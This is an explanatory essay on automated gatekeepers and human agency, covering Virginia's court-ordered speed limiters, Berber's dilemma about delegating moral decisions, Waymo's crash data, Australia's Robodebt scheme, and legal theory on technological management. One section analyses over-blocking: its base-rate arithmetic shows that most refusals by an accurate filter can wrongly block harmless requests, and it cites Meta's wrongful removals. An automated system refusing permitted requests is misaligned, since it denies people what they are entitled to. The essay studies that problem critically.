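# Delegating decisions to automated gatekeepers: preventing harm and keeping human agency

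## What is an automated gatekeeper, and what is the dilemma?

An automated gatekeeper is a technical system that allows or blocks an action, or grants or refuses a request, on its own. Some are simple, like the lock that keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Others are large computer systems that issue benefits, loans or speeding tickets with little help from an official. These systems can prevent harm, but they also take over choices that people used to make, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much that matters.

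One recent example is a speed limiter for cars. Since 1 July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order drivers convicted of reckless driving or racing to install one, and the driver keeps a restricted licence in return. According to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, the device uses GPS data to determine the posted limit and prevents the car from exceeding it. Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* (2026) explains that it only stops further acceleration once the car reaches the limit and doesn't apply the brakes. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in Arlington in which the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

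Without a limiter, the same road might have a sign showing the speed limit, a fine for exceeding it, and a police patrol that makes the fine more likely. A driver can take all of this into account and still do 100 mph. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge who now campaigns for the devices, told WTOP that these penalties have limited effect on some habitual speeders, because a suspension ends and a driver pays off a fine. The limiter works regardless of what the driver thinks of the limit or the penalty.

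Ordinary law still applies, though. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* defines the device by the speed at which a vehicle "is capable of traveling", but it also makes tampering a crime and requires the device to record every attempt. A determined driver can still break the rule by disabling the device. Other states are following. Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?* lists Maryland, whose law took effect in October 2026, and Illinois and Hawaii, whose laws start in 2028. Land Line, a publication for truckers, also raises the worry about how far a government's power to limit people's cars will go.

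### Agency and the loop

If the driver loses anything important, she loses some agency, which is the capacity to understand one's situation, deliberate about it and act intentionally in it. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act morally. A healthy adult is both, while a baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

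Much of the argument depends on the difference between having a capacity and using it. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher accepts that people will probably always be moral agents, whatever machines they build. But he worries that they will have less need and less desire to act as moral agents, and he compares the capacity to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham make a similar distinction about autonomy, by which they mean self-government. A hostage keeps the capacity for self-government but cannot exercise it until someone lets her go. The three authors also distinguish local from global autonomy. An employee whose boss keeps giving her projects she dislikes lacks autonomy over her work but may still run the rest of her life as she pleases.

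By that measure, the Virginia driver's loss is local and rather small. She still decides whether to drive and where to go. Some drivers even choose the limiter. People with too many demerit points get 30 days to decide between a 90-day suspension and nine months with the device.

Writers on automation usually describe a person's role in a decision by its relation to "the loop", the decision process. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Humans are out of the loop when nobody does either. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used these three categories to classify robotic weapons, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023) uses much the same terms for algorithmic decisions of every kind.

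Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process we mean. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when something is in its way. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since she steers and switches the system on and off. If the process is only the control of speed and distance, she merely monitors it and is on the loop. The label depends on the process with the limiter too, where the driver does nearly everything except decide whether the car may go faster than the sign allows. An overseer can also exist in name only. Human Rights Watch counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous where the supervision was too limited to make a real difference.

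### Whose choice does the machine replace?

The speed limiter replaces the choice of a would-be wrongdoer. The driver stands to lose the option of breaking the rule and, with it, the option of keeping the rule because she thinks she ought to. No official loses discretion. If anything, it gives more to the judge, who can now order an alternative to suspension.

A speed camera that issues tickets automatically does nearly the opposite. The driver can still speed, but no police officer decides whether to let her off with a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) groups this with the systems that several countries use to decide on student loans, social benefits and tax returns. Officials once worked out how a general rule should apply to each person. Now they often have little opportunity to question or change the result, and the responsibility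 has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. An automated benefits system therefore reduces the agency of both the official, who loses her discretion, and the applicant, who loses the chance to explain her situation to someone who could change the decision. The applicant has usually done nothing wrong, so an argument that justifies restraining a convicted speeder does not automatically justify these losses.

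Diagnostic systems replace a professional's judgement. Crootof and colleagues mention hospital systems that identify brain haemorrhages and catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor has no wish to do harm and no rule to bend, but she could lose the chance to use a skill that took years to learn, and the habit of weighing the evidence about a patient for herself. Many of these systems only advise, so they are not strictly gatekeepers, but they become gatekeepers in practice when the doctor accepts whatever they recommend.

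### Berber's dilemma

In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, Andrea Berber (2023), a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, argues that humanity may have to choose between a world with less evil and its own role as a moral agent. Her four-step argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as those that can injure people or infringe their rights, and systems that no human fully controls because they extract their own decision rules from data.

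Berber starts from the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea that people are not responsible for what they cannot control, and predicts that people will disown responsibility for what automated systems decide. A banker who refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation, or a doctor who prescribes a treatment after an algorithmic diagnosis, can point out that the system is better at the task than they are and that other people designed and approved it. The engineers will reply that they built something less prone to error than a human, and the legislators that they approved it because the alternative was worse. So many people contributed that none of them caused the bad result alone. Extending responsibility to everyone who uses or tolerates such systems makes things worse, because then everyone is responsible, or no one is. Berber says she is speculating about how people will behave, and she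 leaves open who is really responsible.

Berber next argues that people who do not feel responsible for decisions will become passive and more easily let machines have the final say, which she calls "machine paternalism". She relies partly on Danaher, who expects people to end up rubber-stamping what a system recommends. She adds that people have a motive to hand over moral decisions, because these are stressful and getting one wrong brings guilt, blame and sometimes punishment. She cites studies that link ethical dilemmas at work with occupational stress and with wanting to leave the profession. These studies support the idea that people would like to be rid of such decisions, but do not show that people give them up when a machine is available.

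On the other side of the dilemma, the systems may cause less harm than people do. Berber grants that current systems make errors and violate rights. But in her view, some arguably already make fewer errors than people at certain tasks, such as reading screening images for signs of cancer, and she expects the list to grow as engineers correct mistakes. Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines, could also reduce harm. For the sake of argument, she imagines a machine that always gives the morally correct answer, though a system that makes significantly fewer wrong decisions than humans would be enough.

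If people who hand over their decisions stop acting as moral agents, and if handing them over reduces harm, then the choice is between keeping human moral agency and preventing injuries and deaths among other people.

The speed limiter fits only part of this. It applies a simple rule that anyone can read off a road sign, and a particular judge ordered it, so it is fairly clear who should answer for it. But it involves the same trade-off between preserving choice and preventing harm, which is easier to see in a car than in a neural network.

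### The parallel with the problem of evil

Berber compares the choice with the old theological question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow evil. One answer, which she takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, is that God allows evil because preventing it would mean giving up free will. This answer assumes that a world with free humans contains more evil than a world without them, and that free will is valuable enough to make up for all the harm. On this view, God could have made a world with less evil and no free will, but chose not to. A world in which machines make the decisions resembles the one God rejected, because it contains less evil and humans in it do not act as moral agents. Berber asks whether people should reject it too.

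She notes that the comparison is imperfect, because people who stop making decisions still have free will and could start again, unlike people in a world without it. She adds that stopping for good would have the same consequences as never having had the ability to decide. How reassuring it is that people could start again therefore depends on whether that ability survives disuse, and if Danaher's muscle comparison is right, it may not. The comparison also fails because God could guarantee a world without evil by making one in which humans decide nothing, whereas people would have to hope that the systems they build turn out better than they are.

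The parallel alone does not settle whether agency is worth the harm that comes with it, because the free-will answer assumes that it is. Somebody who doubts that answer in theology has no reason to accept it for machines. The two cases also differ in scale, a point Berber uses later. In the story, God chooses a whole world at once, while people can choose for one kind of decision at a time.

### Three ways out

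One response is to accept automation and give up moral agency where the machines are better. Berber thinks this would change how people see themselves and shift ethics from responsibility towards preventing harm. But she does not find it unthinkable, because people have delegated moral decisions before. Legal systems require individuals not to take justice into their own hands, on the grounds that nobody is impartial in their own dispute, and most people consider this an achievement of civilisation. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a court leaves the decision to a judge, who is also a moral agent and whom others can criticise or overrule. Someone therefore still exercises moral agency, which would not be true if a machine decided.

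People could also refuse to delegate decisions to machines. Some philosophers want to abolish autonomous weapons because nobody could take responsibility for what the weapons do. A narrower proposal is to keep automation but replace opaque models with simpler ones that people can interpret when the stakes are high. Berber objects that bans can hold back scientific and technological progress and may do more damage in the long run.

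The remaining option is the usual compromise of keeping a human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation with reasons for it and makes the final decision. In theory Berber likes this best, because people would keep their autonomy and also avoid their worst mistakes. Her doubts are practical. Developers usually build these systems to decide or recommend on their own and add explanations afterwards, and some models may have no explanation that a human can follow. A human check also takes time, and in medical diagnosis a delay can be fatal. Finally, it is unclear what human reviewers should do when they disagree with a system that is wrong much less often than they are. If they overrule it and turn out to be mistaken, they may be blamed even more, so they have a reason to go along with it even when they think it is wrong.

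Berber suggests deciding domain by domain, or even application by application, rather than treating the choice as all-or-nothing. People might accept automation where it could save hundreds of lives, but perhaps not where the gain is only financial. This approach is sensible, but anyone who weighs saved lives against lost agency has already assumed that some benefits can outweigh the loss. Berber says that people have to settle first whether they can.

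The dilemma depends on two premises. The first is that harms really fall when a machine takes over. If they do not, people would be giving up agency for nothing. Berber mostly supposes this premise for the sake of argument, and the public evidence can be limited even for a device as simple as the limiter. Carscoops reported in July 2026 that Washington, D.C., had released no data on how well its programme, launched the year before, was working. The second premise is that people really lose agency. If they do not, there is no dilemma. A driver who cannot go above 45 mph can still deliberate about nearly everything else she does, while an official who can only read out a computer's decision may no longer do most of what her job once required.

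## Do automated gatekeepers remove the harms they are built to stop?

An automated gatekeeper can make a harmful act impossible, as a speed limiter does when it keeps a car from going above 45 mph. More often it only makes the harm rarer. It can also move the harm elsewhere. A driver with a limiter may borrow a car without one, and a filter that stops fraud may turn away honest applicants, who then bear a loss that used to fall on someone else.

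Making an act impossible does not guarantee less harm. A speed limiter is meant to prevent crashes, but it only blocks speeding, and a driver who keeps to the limit can still run a red light. Whether a gatekeeper reduces harm depends on how many people get hurt with it and without it, including anyone hurt by its own mistakes.

### Waymo's driverless cars

The best evidence that a machine can reduce harm comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its software is more than a gatekeeper because it makes the driving decisions, with nobody at the wheel to approve or stop them. According to Waymo's published crash record, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer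 crashes involving serious injury or death.

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to anyone involved. The reduction varies a lot by crash type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, presumably because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind.

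Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

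The comparison group is everybody who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. The comparison does not show that robotaxis are safer than a sober and attentive driver, or a professional taxi driver, and Waymo says the mileage data for such comparisons do not exist. Human drivers also have older cars on average, but Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent models with human drivers. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone.

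Waymo has an obvious interest in the results, though it releases the underlying data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small.

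This is good support, but it depends on 64 driverless crashes and on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. The mileage also came from Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to disclose it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but the mix of crashes cannot show whether the total fell.

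Waymo's 82% does not cover freeways, where the company had safety problems in November 2026. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company had already stopped freeway service in May over construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

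The crash figures concern other roads, so the ban doesn't refute them. But it points to a weakness that an average can obscure. Unlike a single human driver's misreading of a road closure, a fault in shared software can send three cars into the same closure, and it can recur months after engineers thought they had fixed it.

A lower crash rate also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles fell. Total injuries depend on whether robotaxis replace human driving or add new trips. At Waymo's rates, replacing a million human-driven miles prevents 3.1 injury crashes, and adding a million new miles causes 0.67. Robotaxis would have to add more than four new miles for each one they replaced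 before injuries rose. That seems unlikely, so the premise that robotaxis reduce harm looks sound on city streets.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began with pilots in 2015, aimed to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. After the scheme ended, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Holmes explains how the scheme worked in the report's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

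A computer system compared the income a person had declared for each fortnight with the income her employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a longer period and often for the whole year. If the two did not match and she did not explain why, the system spread the employers' figure evenly over the fortnights in that period. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the system recorded an overpayment and issued a demand for repayment.

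Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully declared zero income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid A$500 each fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (figures invented for simplicity), she appears to owe A$175 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total. She actually owes nothing, yet Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty to the supposed debt.

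The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so that help came when they had no income. Income averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages throughout the year, but many recipients don't have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

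Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for exact payments. Robodebt's designers removed most of this work because the savings depended on doing so. Recipients now had to disprove the debt online, sometimes for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. From September 2016 they sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

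In the pilots only about 40% of people had made contact. Some people's letters went to old addresses. Other people went online and confirmed the correct yearly total without any warning that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after two people had challenged theirs in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. When the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, presented the Commission's report, he said 526,000 people had unlawful debts (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). He also read out the Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971.4 million to run and wind up and saved A$406.2 million, a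 net loss of A$565.2 million. The government had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them.

The mistakes were easy to find. The social services department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts for the same reason, but officials corrected those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the system was raising accurate debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the earlier investigation, and that another had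 misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

The computer was only partly to blame for the false debts. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied. A clerk following that method would have produced the same false debts. Automation made them easy to produce in enormous numbers, and it removed the officer who might have noticed that a student had worked only in the summer. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it could not step outside its rules. Robodebt shows that a machine can apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anybody stops it, not that machines make more errors than people at the same task.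 The system was meant to prevent a loss to taxpayers, but much of the harm it caused fell on people with very little money.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even an accurate gatekeeper can wrongly refuse many people. Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and correctly judges 99% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes.

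This happens because harmless requests are so much more common that 1% of them outnumbers nearly all of the harmful ones. The same filter looks very different when harmful requests are common:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
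| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of refusals that are mistaken is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. When harmful requests are rare, catching more of them barely lowers this share. A filter that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would still be wrong in 91% of its refusals. To get that below 10%, it would have to block only about 1 in 9,000 harmless requests instead of 1 in 100.

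A second check helps much more. If another test with the same error rates examined only the 10,980 blocked requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would release all but about 100 of the harmless ones and still stop 980 of the harmful ones. Mistakes would fall to about 9% of refusals. Robodebt's designers removed the second check and extended the search from the 20,000 most suspicious files a year to hundreds of thousands of weaker cases. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. In practice, though, human reviewers may repeat a machine's errors instead of catching them.

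A filter can be worth using even if most of what it blocks is harmless, as long as the harm it prevents is serious enough to justify its mistakes. The filter in the example blocks about ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That ratio is reasonable for screening luggage for bombs, where a mistake means a two-minute bag search, but not for screening out rude comments if a mistake means that somebody loses her account.

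In early 2025, Meta reduced wrongful removals of social media posts partly by letting more harm through. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that January that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024. This was less than 1% of what people posted, but he thought that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta then limited its automatic searches to serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and began to rely on users' reports for lesser ones. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. These are the company's own measurements.

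Mistakes in the serious categories also cause harm. In July 2025 the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had banned after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A false accusation like this does much more damage than losing a post, even if the company later restores the account.

### When harm really falls

Berber's first premise, that harm falls when the machine takes over, is strongest when people can recognise the harm without relying on the machine. People can identify an injury crash without Waymo's software. In Robodebt, the income average was often the only evidence that an overpayment existed, so there was often no independent way to check the system's result. Content moderation falls in between, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as harassment.

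Outsiders also need to be able to count the errors, including wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals are harder to count than crashes because a person who is refused may give up, and her silence then looks like agreement. The Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them.

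Finally, wrongful refusals must be quick and easy to correct, or the harm they do may offset the harm prevented. Robodebt's victims have waited years for compensation. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the new money, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Officials said in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that they expected the first of the new payments before the end of 2026, ten years after the online system went into full operation.

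## What changes when a rule becomes a barrier nobody can break?

A driver who keeps to a 45 mph limit and a driver whose car can't go faster than 45 mph may look the same to a bystander. Berber's second premise implies that the driver with the limiter has still lost something. Legal philosophers who agree usually start with how an ordinary rule affects the people who must follow it.

### How law works on people

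*Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) describes how lawmakers publish a standard and announce a penalty for breaking it, and how officials penalize at least some of the people who do. This process affects a driver through her own thinking, and she can still decide to ignore the limit.

This works only on beings who can understand a rule, weigh it up and change what they do. Lucy, who teaches law at Durham University, says it would be silly to order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year. The rules also have to be fit to guide someone. Following the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, Lucy lists eight conditions. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They should apply only to future conduct, and officials should enforce them as written.

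A barrier works even when the people it restricts don't know about it. Suppose a software update lowers the top speed of every car on one street overnight, but nobody announces it and the sign still shows the old limit. The update would still keep every car within the new limit, whereas a law changed this way would fail because drivers would have no way of knowing what limit to follow.

### Designing the breach out

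Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, calls this way of controlling behaviour technological management. In a definition that Lucy quotes, it typically involves "the design of products or places, or the automation of processes". The aim is either to make the unwanted act impossible, as a speed limiter does, or to remove the people who would otherwise take part in it, as a driverless taxi does. The people in charge must also, in Brownsword's words, "monitor whether the control system is producing the required pattern" and repair the system when it isn't.

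Physical barriers such as fences and safes have controlled behaviour for centuries. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made the idea prominent in legal theory in the late 1990s. He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online is software code. Brownsword asks what happens when architecture replaces law instead of supporting it.

Brownsword worries about what unbreakable barriers do to a moral community, by which he means one whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only because she fears a fine falls short of that ideal, but the decision is still hers and she may come to see the point of the limit. If no car can exceed the limit, drivers' reasons make no difference to whether they obey it. Whether they then deserve credit for driving safely is a separate question. *Legal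 Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, attributes to Brownsword the view that a law nobody can disobey is really a form of management, and adds that the same is true of a norm nobody can contest in court.

In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword considers what conditions a moral community might set on using such barriers, rather than concluding that all of them are wrong. Much depends on how many areas of life they cover, since a locked drugs cabinet still leaves a pharmacist plenty of other occasions to be honest.

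The contrast with law can also be overstated. Lucy thinks law and technological management differ in kind, although he places them at two ends of a spectrum with things like speed humps in between. *Is code destined to supersede law?*, a reply to Brownsword and two other scholars, accepts that law is changing in important ways but cautions against exaggerating how conceptually new this is. Virginia's limiter supports the caution, because the law against tampering gives the driver a rule to think about as well as a barrier.

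### The car that would not start

The United States tried a barrier on millions of drivers in the 1970s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people who didn't wear seat belts, mainly with airbags. When airbags fell behind schedule, it required ignition interlocks as a stopgap. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the requirement took effect on 15 August 1973 for cars of model year 1974. The engine would not start until the driver had sat down and then fastened the belt or pulled it out at least four inches. The order mattered because owners of earlier cars, which had only a buzzer, had silenced it by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them.

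The seat belt interlock worked at first. In a study at 138 sites in and around six cities, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities found 67% against 28%. Still, at least a third of drivers went unbelted in cars that weren't supposed to start without a belt. The gains then shrank as more owners disconnected the system. In reply to a letter from Senator Thomas Eagleton in November 1974, NHTSA explained that owners were free to do this because its rules covered only what manufacturers installed at the factory.

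NHTSA had some warning of this. In a rental-car trial before the rule, drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on about 50% with only a reminder, which was not a significant difference. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

Many owners complained to Congress. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and members were impressed by the volume and vehemence of their mail, according to TIME's 1974 news report *SAFETY*. The ban became law in October 1974, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*, about 14 months after the rule took effect. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When researchers tested the new reminder on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

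No American state required adults to wear a seat belt when the interlock was introduced, so the revolt against it wasn't a defence of the freedom to break a rule, though people often describe it that way. The interlock also stopped people from doing things that few would think of forbidding, such as letting the engine idle with the belt off. State belt laws came later, mostly after 1984. With fines and well-publicised police campaigns, they did much to raise belt use to 75% by the early 2000s, higher than the interlock ever achieved. The comparison isn't fair, because by then belts were more comfortable and the public knew that they saved lives. Still, it shows that a rule people can break sometimes produces more compliance than a barrier they resent.

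### Latour and delegated morality

In his 1992 essay *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour used the seat belt to argue that devices produce much of a society's moral behavior. He thought sociologists who study only people can't explain why people behave as well as they do, because part of the explanation lies in objects to which somebody has delegated a task. For example, a hotel manager tired of asking guests to leave their keys at the desk attaches a heavy weight to each key, and guests become glad to hand it in. A speed bump slows drivers in place of a police officer, who can't stand in the road all day.

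Latour describes a car whose alarm sounds until he fastens his seat belt. He has a mechanic disconnect the sensor, and engineers respond with a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes, so he can no longer misbehave. He concludes that the morality belongs to the whole arrangement of driver, car, engineers and police, rather than to him or the car alone.

If Latour is right that devices have always helped people to behave, Brownsword draws too sharp a contrast between people who choose well and people whom devices control. But Latour explains how good behaviour comes about, while Brownsword is interested in the reasons behind it. A guest who hands in his key because it is ruining his pocket has given no thought to the hotel. That is fine if all that matters is getting the keys back. If his reasons matter too, he is an example of the loss that worries Brownsword, and Latour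 has not shown that the worry is mistaken.

The self-fastening belts that manufacturers actually sold were also easier to escape than Latour's. They had to have an easy release. In one common design, the shoulder belt moved by itself but the driver had to fasten the lap belt, which many people never did.

### Agency without autonomy

Lucy needs an account of agency to say what a barrier takes away. On his "thin view", an agent needs little more than the capacity for understanding, deliberation and intentional action. This includes being able to form a plan, even one as modest as a trip to the supermarket, see how it is going and adjust it. Many animals probably count as agents on this view.

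Lucy's account of autonomy follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom autonomous people can step back from their desires and decide which to act on. Frankfurt calls a creature that never does this a "wanton". A man who gambles every night because he feels like it, and never wonders whether he wants to be that sort of person, can still read the odds and plan his journey to the casino, so he has agency but little autonomy. Lucy's opposite case is somebody who decides after reflection to spend her life in contemplation while other people look after her. She needs hardly any agency to be autonomous, at least in what Lucy calls the "skimmed" sense. "Full-fat" autonomy requires agency as well, because it means carrying out in the world what one has decided to want.

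A barrier can reduce a person's agency while leaving their autonomy intact, or even serving it. A driver who knows she speeds when she is angry might ask for a speed limiter because she doesn't want to act on that impulse. She gives up some options, but by an autonomous choice. If someone installed the limiter without asking her, she would lose the same options without having chosen to.

### Lucy's thought experiment

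Lucy asks what would happen if technology replaced most of private law, which governs dealings between individuals. Contracts would run automatically on a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter. Geofences, virtual boundaries that devices enforce, would keep people off land they had no right to enter. A secure register would settle who owned what. Infallible driverless cars and robot surgeons would end most tort claims for careless injury.

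Lucy is tempted to say that, all else being equal, a world where nobody could break the rules would contain less agency. Nobody would decide whether to keep a contract, and people would have little reason to discuss what counts as reasonable care. Nobody could contest the register through argument unless its designers had built in a way to question it.

At the end of his article, Lucy considers the objection that most of the lost options are options to break the law, so there is no reason to regret them. He replies that people could regret them only if agency has value apart from the good or harm people do with it. His own example suggests a better answer. A tenant who is a week late with the rent can phone her landlord, and he can let it go. If the lock on her flat changes itself at midnight, they lose the chance for her to explain and for him to be generous, though neither of them wanted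 to do anything wrong.

### Has the agency only moved?

Lucy considers two arguments that agency would not shrink, one of which is that people would use it elsewhere. Freed from contracts and boundary disputes, they could hunt in the morning and criticise after dinner, as Marx and Engels imagined, and they might make better choices. Lucy accepts that this could happen but thinks it unlikely, because the companies now developing the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This forecast about companies is rather quick, because a washing machine can free up an afternoon even if its manufacturer doesn't respect anyone's agency. What people do with the time is an empirical question, and Lucy offers no evidence about it.

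The other argument is that agency passes to the machines. Lucy takes this seriously because his thin view seems to allow it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt uses the term "data-driven agency" for the agency of systems that perceive their surroundings through digital data and act on it. One of her examples is an application that turns on the heating when the temperature drops. Lucy concludes that nobody who holds the thin view can dismiss this as fake agency.

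Lucy replies that the machines' agency doesn't make up for the loss. Tools are valuable because they are useful to somebody, whereas people, and quite possibly animals, are valuable in themselves. On one Kantian account, this is because they can set their own goals. Moving agency from people to tools is therefore a loss even if the total stays the same. The reply is convincing, but it creates a problem for Lucy, because if the value lies in the beings who have agency, people shouldn't be worrying about the total amount of agency in the world.

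### Can agency be measured?

Lucy nevertheless wants to show that phrases like "less agency" make sense, because his whole argument uses them. He borrows a method that the political philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom.

The method starts by listing actions, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a man tenses his forefinger, pulls a trigger, shoots a hostage-taker and saves four lives. Carter counts this as one action. Tensing the finger is the "basic" action, one the man doesn't perform by doing something else, and the rest are descriptions of it, provided he could in principle have foreseen them. Carter also counts types of action, so buying a book is one type whichever book it is. He counts only actions that are possible in combination. For example, two people wedged together in a crowd may be unable to raise their arms at the same time, although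 both can shout.

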